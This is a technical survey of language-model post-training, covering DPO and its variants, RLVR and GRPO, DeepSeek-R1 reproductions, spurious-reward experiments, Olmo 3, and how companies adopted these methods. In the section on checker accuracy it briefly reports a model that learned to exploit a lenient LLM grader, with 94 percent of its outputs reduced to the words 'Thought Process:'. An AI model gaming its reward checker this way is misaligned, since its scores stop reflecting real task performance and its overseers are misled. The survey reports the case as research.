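No one appears to have counted how many papers proposed new losses and how many studied data or online training. The closest evidence is Li's list of 19 variants, all from 2024, among the 51 post-training algorithms in Li's software. Li chose the list for a comparison, so it doesn't measure how research attention was divided, but it suggests that the variants multiplied quickly.

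Cost is a plausible reason. Li completed about 240 training runs in roughly 235 GPU-hours, about one GPU-hour each, whereas testing new preference data means paying for labels. Many studies also used the same data. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) trained with six algorithms, including DPO, SimPO, ORPO and RLOO, all on UltraFeedback. An experiment that uses the same pairs for every method can't show that the pairs matter more than the method.

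Li estimates that changing the loss shifts GSM8K scores by about one point, compared with about nine for switching from offline to online training and about 50 for using a larger model. These figures come from one model family and mostly one test. On MATH, the best and worst of the five methods differed by only about half a point. Li compares this to generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for generating images, where a 2018 study found that most variants were no better than the original once researchers compared them fairly.

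Researchers had good reasons to study losses, though, because DPO can overfit and can make the chosen answer less likely, and a better formula might fix this. Some ideas also reached major models. According to *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO plus an extra term, weighted at 0.2, that keeps the chosen answer likely. ORPO's loss contains a similar term. Other groups also learned from the comparisons that they could safely use plain DPO and work on other things. In 2024, for example, Ivison and colleagues wrote that the variants performed similarly and chose to test data instead.

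### When theory favors each method

With unlimited data and models that can represent any behavior, DPO and RLHF have the same best solution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one or both models are too limited. If the reward model can express people's true preferences but the policy can't express the ideal behavior, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it can learn the correct reward and then find the best policy the model can express. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use one. If both are limited in matching ways, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

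RLHF can also need fewer comparisons than DPO. Suppose an answer has $d$ features, but its reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a suitable reward model's error shrinks at about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the reward model would need roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons, ignoring constants. Real reward models may not find the relevant features so efficiently, so this difference could explain PPO's small lead but can't be used to estimate its size.

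*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can be counterproductive when the policy is limited. A statistical estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of possibilities it can choose from. DPO can choose only among reward functions that the policy can represent, so it is misspecified when the true reward function is not one of them.

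In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first answer more likely always makes the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has a probability of one third. If nearly all the preference pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ because the first usually wins. With $\beta=1$ and only these pairs, $\theta$ ends at 1, the best answer's probability falls from 33 to 9 percent, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85. RLHF with a correct reward model would lower $\theta$ instead.

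A language model has billions of parameters and is much less constrained, but changing the probability of one answer still affects others. Lopsided data is also realistic, because a fixed dataset may seldom include the best answers a newer model could write. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds extra variables to the loss so that the learned reward doesn't have to match what the policy can represent. They report that it agrees with held-out human preferences more often than DPO does.

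### Weak answers can make useful pairs

Despite these limits, DPO stayed in open recipes, partly because researchers found that its training data could be much cheaper than they had assumed. In July 2025, Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is, so a model could learn from a pair even if both answers were worse than its own.

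They showed this by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model imitated its training answers. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught the model to write more headings but not when to stop, and the number rose to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it close to 5.9.

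The team then tried the idea on Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe, in which a pool of strong models had answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o had rated the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models. They always marked the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without checking which was better. Generating the data took about 6 percent of the original computing power. After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks.

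Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone would not have worked. In a version with Llama models, reported by Geng and Lambert, it lowered the model's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3. DPO on the pairs raised the score to 81.5, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 75.7. The gains shrink when the chosen answers are much worse than the model's own.

These results are compatible with the evidence for online training, because Geng and colleagues compared their cheap pairs with Tülu 3's expensive ones, not with PPO or online DPO. They found that offline DPO can get the same benefit from much cheaper pairs, which helps explain why groups kept using it even when they had better methods available.

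Ai2 used the idea when it had trouble with DPO while developing Olmo 3. According to Geng and Lambert's slides from July 2026, the team added weak models to the pool that supplied the answers, picked the worst answer as the rejected one, and included pairs based on model size. Hugging Face arrived at a similar setup for SmolLM 3.

The slides also list problems that a loss function wouldn't fix. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and some scored better on tests for hallucination (making things up) but seemed to hallucinate more in use. The team traced this mismatch to a bias toward certain answer lengths. It also found that the best SFT model was not always the best starting point for DPO. One version scored lower than another after SFT but much higher after DPO.

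## How did reinforcement learning with checkable answers become a standard stage?

In 2024 most open recipes still ended with DPO, because training on new answers needed a trustworthy scorer. Such a scorer is easy to build for some tasks, since a short program can compare a model's final answer with an answer key. In November 2024, Ai2 ended its Tülu 3 recipe with reinforcement learning on such tasks and called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose ability came mostly from the same kind of training, and many groups tried to reproduce it.

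### The Tülu 3 recipe

Ai2 counts choosing prompts as the first of the recipe's four stages. Lambert and colleagues started from about 23 million prompts, most of them from a single mathematics collection, and used about 939,000 for SFT. Where public data was scarce, they had GPT-4o write new problems. Each request included one of about 250,000 short character descriptions, such as a machine learning researcher, to keep the problems varied. They also checked licenses and left out the ShareGPT conversations that earlier open models had relied on, because the people who posted them had not agreed to their use in training.

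For the DPO stage, the Tülu 3 team updated UltraFeedback's procedure with newer models. In 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, which made the data partly on-policy. Adding such pairs gave better average scores than using only other models' answers. The team chose a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. In a comparison with little tuning, PPO with a reward model scored slightly lower than DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

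They kept PPO for the last stage. RLVR has the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, but a checking function replaces the reward model:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training set had 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. For the math problems, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one. It did not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earned the same reward as a sound solution. Each type of constraint had its own checking function. The model lost 10 points if it reached the length limit before finishing an answer.

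Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the reward from the program that checked answers, but this made the results noisier. The reward model was still useful, because PPO's value model worked best when it started from the reward model's weights.

### What each stage added

The averages in this table cover 12 tests for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. Each cell lists the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

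| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

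DPO accounts for most of the improvement after SFT at every size. RLVR added 0.4 points to the small model's average and nothing to the 70-billion-parameter model's. The lack of improvement in the larger model may be due more to the training settings than to the method. The team had lowered the learning rate after higher ones made training unstable, and the model changed little during training. It also had little room left to improve on GSM8K.

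The strongest evidence for RLVR comes from the 405-billion-parameter model, whose MATH score rose by 7.4 points. Nearly half of that gain, 3.5 points, only recovered what the model had lost during DPO. The team used only MATH problems for RLVR at this size, because the model had little left to learn from GSM8K and the instruction data had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 steps and was still rising when the computing budget ran out after 75.

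The results on Ai2's unseen tests were less encouraging. The small model's gains on MATH and GSM8K partly carried over to DeepMind Mathematics, where RLVR raised its score from 33.0 to 35.4. The final model followed the instructions in 82.4 percent of IFEval's prompts but only 24.3 percent of those in IFEval-OOD, which has different constraints. Meta's Llama 3.1 models showed a similar gap, so RLVR can't be the only cause. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models that do well on IFEval have mostly learned its 25 types of constraint.

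Pushing harder on the checkable tasks brought some runs of the small model to 89.4 percent on GSM8K, but these models tended to do worse on other tests. Starting RLVR from the SFT model instead of the DPO model produced equally high training rewards but usually lower test scores.

### An old idea with a new name

Lambert and Timbers say the term RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 paper. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey by two independent researchers, confirms this. The Tülu 3 abstract calls RLVR a novel method, but the paper later describes it as a simplified form of existing approaches.

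One of those approaches is STaR, from 2022, in which a model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. This is rejection sampling with an answer key as the scorer. TRICE, from 2023, also used known answers to improve a model's reasoning. VinePPO, from 2024, ran a variant of PPO on GSM8K and MATH with a reward for correct answers, which is very close to what Ai2 did. Other groups had trained models on feedback from running the code the models wrote.

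DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, from February 2024, introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, although its main experiments used a trained reward model to score answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not publish the training method.

Ai2's contribution was therefore narrower than the abstract suggests. Ai2 made this training one stage of a recipe for a general assistant, extended it from mathematics to following precise instructions, and released the prompts, checking functions and code. Two months later, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that they had applied the recipe, with a longer RLVR stage, to Ai2's own base models.

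### How GRPO works

Even without a reward model, Tülu 3's RLVR stage had to fit three networks in memory, including PPO's value model. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the team saved computing power by using a value model with 8 billion parameters. They also suggested GRPO as an alternative to PPO.

GRPO drops the value model and draws a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

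$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and the update then works much as in PPO, with the same kind of limit on how far a token's probability can move.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and two answers are correct. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct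 answers are rarer.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 90 percent of the time gets all eight attempts right in 43 percent of groups, and one that solves it 5 percent of the time gets all eight wrong in 66 percent. Problems therefore have to suit the model's current ability, and they stop being useful as it improves.

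### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by running GRPO on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the requested format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

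Lambert and Timbers list the stages that DeepSeek then used for R1 itself:

1. SFT on a small set of long, readable solutions, called a cold start.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model to build a new, broader SFT dataset.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning, which also covered ordinary requests.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output. RLVR played a larger role in R1 than in Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe, where it was a short final step that added a few points on chosen tests. It produced most of R1's reasoning ability, and SFT served partly to gather and clean up the reasoning that the model had developed through reinforcement learning.

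Gupta and Joshi credit R1 with popularizing RLVR and write that the method now underlies most open reasoning models. R1 had open weights and a detailed paper, but DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so others set out to make an open recipe.

### What the reproductions established

Within days, researchers at Berkeley released TinyZero, a project that trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the developers put the cost at under $30. This showed that the basic effect did not need a giant model, though one arithmetic game is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

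Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the missing data and code. Its clearest success was with distillation. It published a large set of solutions generated by R1 and used data of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. It did not repeat the full R1 training run.

GRPO was not essential to getting results like R1-Zero's. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, went back to plain PPO and removed the KL penalty. Starting from Qwen2.5 32B, it reported better results than DeepSeek got with R1-Zero's method on the same base model, in about a tenth of the training steps.

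DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua in March 2025, found that the R1 paper left out important details. With the same Qwen base model, ordinary GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported. Several changes raised the score to 50 percent. One discarded groups in which all answers earned the same reward and drew replacements. Another penalized answers that hit the length limit less harshly. As Gupta and Joshi explain, penalizing a sound solution because it ran out of space adds noise to the reward.

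Dr. GRPO, a correction published the same month, addressed two terms in GRPO's formula. One of them divides an answer's loss by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. This can train a model to make its wrong answers longer, so longer answers during training are not always a sign of deeper reasoning.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying them by 8/7 gives exactly the RLOO advantages that Ahmadian and colleagues had used for ordinary preference training a year earlier. Removing the division also changes how much each problem counts. A problem with one correct answer in eight now has 44 percent as much total absolute advantage as a problem with four, compared with 66 percent when the division is kept.

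Together, these projects gave outsiders working code and a reasonable idea of which parts of R1's method mattered. Most of them used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and this turned out to be a problem.

### How accurate does the checker have to be?

A program that checks answers can be wrong. If it compares text, it may reject "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs.

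If a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, and the errors are random, the signal that reaches the model shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 40 percent of verdicts reversed, $J$ is 0.2, which should slow learning without stopping it. One experiment in the survey fits this well. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 percent. However, Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

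Grading errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse than random ones. When researchers replaced the checking program with a language model that too readily approved answers with certain openings, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

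In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a popular model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, improved at mathematics even when rewarded at random. A coin flip has a $J$ of zero and carries no information about correctness, so the model should have learned no mathematics from it. The team, from the University of Washington and Ai2, trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps under several reward rules. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500.

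| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in a box, as the instructions asked | +13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers produced more than four-fifths of the gain from rewarding correct ones. This did not hold for most other models. Ai2's OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct answers, and spurious rewards barely changed the Llama models or made them worse. Among Qwen models, the smaller ones benefited less from random rewards.

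Rewards not based on correct answers also helped much less on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's score. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it had no way to run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and those without it 28.0 percent, so a shift toward code should raise the score. But if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have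 raised the score only to 60.9 percent, and the model reached 70.8 percent with random rewards. The shift can therefore account for at most about half of the gain.

The first version of the paper did not settle why random rewards produced gains. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on probability changes, which they say favors habits the model already has. With a 20 percent limit, a token with a probability of 85 percent can rise to certainty, while one with a probability of 1 percent stops gaining at 1.2 percent. Random updates could then gradually strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do, which for Qwen included a useful way of solving problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that under random rewards the limit mainly makes the model's output less varied, and that this does not cause the gains.

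*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Its researchers repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B, while training with random or incorrect rewards became unstable. The small effect on AIME 2025 fits this explanation. But contamination may not explain everything, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depended on the starting model and the prompt. Meaningless strings of tokens produced very different results when they followed a line asking the model to solve a math problem. This pattern appeared in OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 as well as Qwen2.5.

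A researcher who tests a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math and sees a gain of 20 points has not yet shown that the reward works better than a random one. Shao and colleagues list about ten recent papers, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, that drew their conclusions mainly or only from Qwen models. They reran two published methods on other models, one that trains on the model's own majority answers to the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both methods worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

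The case for RLVR still stands, since correct rewards helped OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 had shown gains on Llama. But this result weakens many claims about which version of RLVR works best, because researchers had tested so many versions on the same model, one that improves even with flawed rewards. With a few more training runs, a random-reward control and a second model family would have exposed much of this problem.

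### Olmo 3 keeps all three stages

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and all of their pretraining data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) cite the spurious-reward results as one reason for also publishing RL-Zero, a set of models trained with RLVR straight from the 7-billion-parameter base model. They removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data, which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen, so other researchers can study RLVR without wondering whether the model has seen the answers.

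The main reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order as Tülu 3. The SFT data changed the most. It contains about 2.3 million examples with long written-out reasoning, most of it generated by the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO pairs contrast a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's, an idea called delta learning. RLVR uses an extended version of GRPO and covers code and general chat as well as mathematics and precise instructions.

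The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last column is Olmo 3.1, for which Ai2 continued the same RLVR run.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
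| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

SFT on other models' reasoning accounted for most of the model's performance in mathematics. The model solved 95.6 percent of MATH before any training on preference pairs or rewards, so this test can no longer measure much of what the later stages add.

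DPO improved programming, puzzles and chat but made the model worse at following precise instructions. RLVR then raised instruction following above its level before DPO. It also slowly removed the gain in chat, and by the end of the longer run the AlpacaEval score was back at exactly its SFT level. Factual recall ended below where it began. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Ettinger and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points for AlpacaEval and 0.5 for AIME 2024. The first 750 steps added only 0.8 points on AIME 2024. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RLVR lowered the AIME 2024 score from 74.6 to 71.6.

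Scores from a single sequence of training stages can't show whether a stage was necessary, because a later stage might have made up for a missing one. Ettinger and colleagues tested DPO more directly and found that RLVR improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This agrees with the earlier Tülu 3 result, though both come from Ai2. Other open reasoning models skipped some stages. OpenThoughts3 and s1 used only SFT, and SmolLM used SFT and DPO.

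The evidence for longer RLVR is easier to interpret because only the length of training changed. Ai2 reports in its *Olmo 3* announcement that the extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the rate of $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimates, that is about $226,000, compared with $2.75 million for all of the original 32-billion-parameter training. The model's IFBench score rose by 20 points and its AIME 2025 score by almost six. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it had run out of computing power, and the scores had not levelled off by then.

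## Did large companies take their methods from open recipes?

Olmo 3 and the other open recipes use mostly the same methods as much larger companies. In 2024, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft all described models that they had trained with DPO. But companies had invented some of the methods themselves, and they rarely explain in their reports where an idea came from, so this overlap is not enough to show that they learned how to post-train from open recipes.

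### Where each method appeared first

The table below includes Anthropic's Constitutional AI (December 2022), which used a model's judgments, guided by written principles, in place of human labels for harmlessness. It also includes *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), which describes Mixtral Instruct, a chat model from the French company Mistral AI.

| Method | First publication | First open recipe | First company report | Direction |
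|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO paper, May 2023 (Stanford) | Zephyr, October 2023 (Hugging Face) | Mixtral Instruct, January 2024 (Mistral AI) | University to industry |
| Rejection sampling | WebGPT, December 2021 (OpenAI), for choosing answers only | RAFT, April 2023 (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | WebGPT, then Llama 2 Chat, July 2023 (Meta) | Industry to open groups |
| AI feedback | Constitutional AI, December 2022 (Anthropic) | AlpacaFarm, May 2023 (Stanford) | Constitutional AI | Industry to open groups |
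| RLVR | Several forerunners from 2022 on; the name comes from Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, November 2024 (Ai2 and the University of Washington) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (DeepSeek) | Both at about the same time |

The company column covers only developers that train their own base models, so it leaves out Intel's Neural Chat, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The cases listed are early and well documented, but there may be earlier ones. A company can also use a method long before publishing anything about it.

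DPO is the only one of the four methods that clearly moved from a university to industry. RAFT came out three months before Llama 2, but that left Meta very little time to adopt the idea, and Meta had probably started earlier.

DeepSeek-V3 came out only a month after Tülu 3, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have borrowed from Ai2. Lambert says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (June 2026) that DeepSeek did something remarkably similar without using the name RLVR. The spread of the GRPO algorithm is easier to trace. DeepSeek published it, Alibaba adopted and cited it in 2024, and Ai2 used an extended version in Olmo 3.

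### What the companies cited, and the reasons they gave

NVIDIA published its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) in June, and Meta followed with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) in July. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) came out that December. Meta published a shorter announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the following April.

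| Model | Post-training | Work credited for the methods | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | SFT, then DPO | DPO paper | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | SFT, DPO, then three rounds of NVIDIA's own variant | DPO paper | The variant reduces DPO's overfitting |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds of reward modeling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | DPO paper, Llama 2, a 2022 Anthropic paper | Simpler, more stable and easier to scale than PPO |
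| Qwen2.5 | SFT, DPO, then GRPO | DPO and GRPO papers | DPO suits tasks that have known answers but are hard for a reward model to judge |
| Phi-4 | SFT, then two rounds of DPO | DPO paper | To match human preferences and steer the model away from unwanted answers |
| Llama 4 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO | None | Heavy SFT and DPO restrict exploration during reinforcement learning |

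None of these companies credits Zephyr or Tülu 2 for its use of DPO. This is only weak evidence that open recipes had no influence, because researchers usually cite the paper that introduced an algorithm, not the model that led them to try it.

Zephyr, which was built on Mistral's base model and trained with DPO, scored higher on MT-Bench than Mistral's own SFT-only chat model. Mistral's next chat model, released about two months after Zephyr, also used DPO. Someone at Mistral had very likely noticed Zephyr's result, but "Mixtral of Experts", the paper describing the new model, cites only the DPO paper for the method.

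"Mixtral of Experts" reproduces a Chatbot Arena ranking from December 22, 2023, which gives Mixtral Instruct 1121 points and the largest Tülu 2 model, also trained with DPO, 1110. At those scores, Mixtral would win about 52 percent of votes between the two. Mistral's researchers therefore knew of at least one open DPO model by the time they wrote the paper. But the ranking was made after Mixtral was trained, so it can't show why they chose DPO.

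### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta gave the most detailed account of how a large company used DPO. Each round had five steps:

1. Annotators talked to recent versions of the model, compared two answers at each turn, and rated how much better the preferred one was. They sometimes edited it to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each prompt, usually the best model from the previous round wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked one.
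4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers, along with synthetic data and a little human-written data.
5. It then applied DPO, mainly with the newest comparisons.

At each training stage, Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

Meta used DPO differently from Zephyr, which learned from a fixed set of answers by other models. Meta kept collecting comparisons of answers from its own latest models, so its data was much closer to on-policy. Meta got some of the benefit of online training while keeping DPO's simple loss.

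Meta's researchers write that they also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. They published no scores for this comparison, so outsiders can't check how carefully they tuned PPO. By contrast, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO performed slightly better in their controlled comparison.

The need to manage a large team also influenced the choice. Interconnects quotes a member of Meta's post-training team as saying that people could work separately on coding or mathematics and feed their data into "the same, simple loop". Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preferences rather than demonstrations.

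Meta also changed the DPO loss to exclude formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so DPO pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. Meta's researchers suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

Meta's researchers cite two papers from 2024 for the extra term that keeps the chosen answer likely. One came from Meta and New York University, and the other from the startup Abacus.AI, which had used a similar fix to train an open-weight model called Smaug. This is one of the few places in company reports where a company traces part of its recipe to a group that was releasing open models.

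Meta was also using checkable answers four months before Tülu 3, though only to filter training data. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help and could make it worse, so Meta's researchers ran the generated code through automatic checks, had the model revise code that failed, and kept only the conversations whose final code passed. This produced about a million coding examples for SFT.

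### How other companies changed DPO

NVIDIA's researchers saw the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fall during DPO. When they trained for long enough, a gain on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU. They attributed part of the problem to the fact that DPO does not account for how much better the chosen answer is. It keeps pushing the probabilities of the two answers apart even when the rejected one is nearly as good.

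NVIDIA's variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), trains the model so that its implied rewards for two answers differ by as much as the reward model's scores do. If the scores differ by 0.4, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, RPO stops widening the gap between the implied rewards once it reaches 0.4. A difference of 3 corresponds to a 95 percent chance.

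| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After three rounds of RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (corrected version) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 79.9 |

DPO did little for Nemotron-4 on these tests, and most of the improvement came during the RPO training that followed. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two losses, because RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 preference pairs, while DPO used 160,000.

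Alibaba used DPO for tasks with checkable answers. It had its SFT model answer new problems in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following, then paired answers that passed the checks, as the chosen responses, with ones that failed, as the rejected responses. This gave about 150,000 pairs. Alibaba then ran GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Ai2 had just done the opposite in Tülu 3, using DPO for general preferences and reinforcement learning for checkable answers. The two reports came out a month apart, and neither team appears to have been following the other.

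Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen2.5, used DPO for both of its preference stages. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba first trained the model on a prepared set of preference pairs, then had it write new answers and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

Microsoft's researchers worried that most tokens in a long solution have little to do with whether it is correct. For Phi-4, they had a model complete partial solutions many times and measured how often it reached the right answer. Sometimes a single token changed that rate sharply, so they built preference pairs whose answers share the same beginning and differ only in that token. This round of training used about 250,000 pairs, including a small amount of safety data. In one of their examples, a correct solution contained a token that made success less likely, and ordinary DPO would have strongly reinforced that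 token.

The settings that companies published also give some idea of whether they copied open recipes.

| DPO run | Learning rate | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO paper's default | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 |
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | $3\times10^{-8}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Llama 3 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | $7\times10^{-7}$ | not reported |

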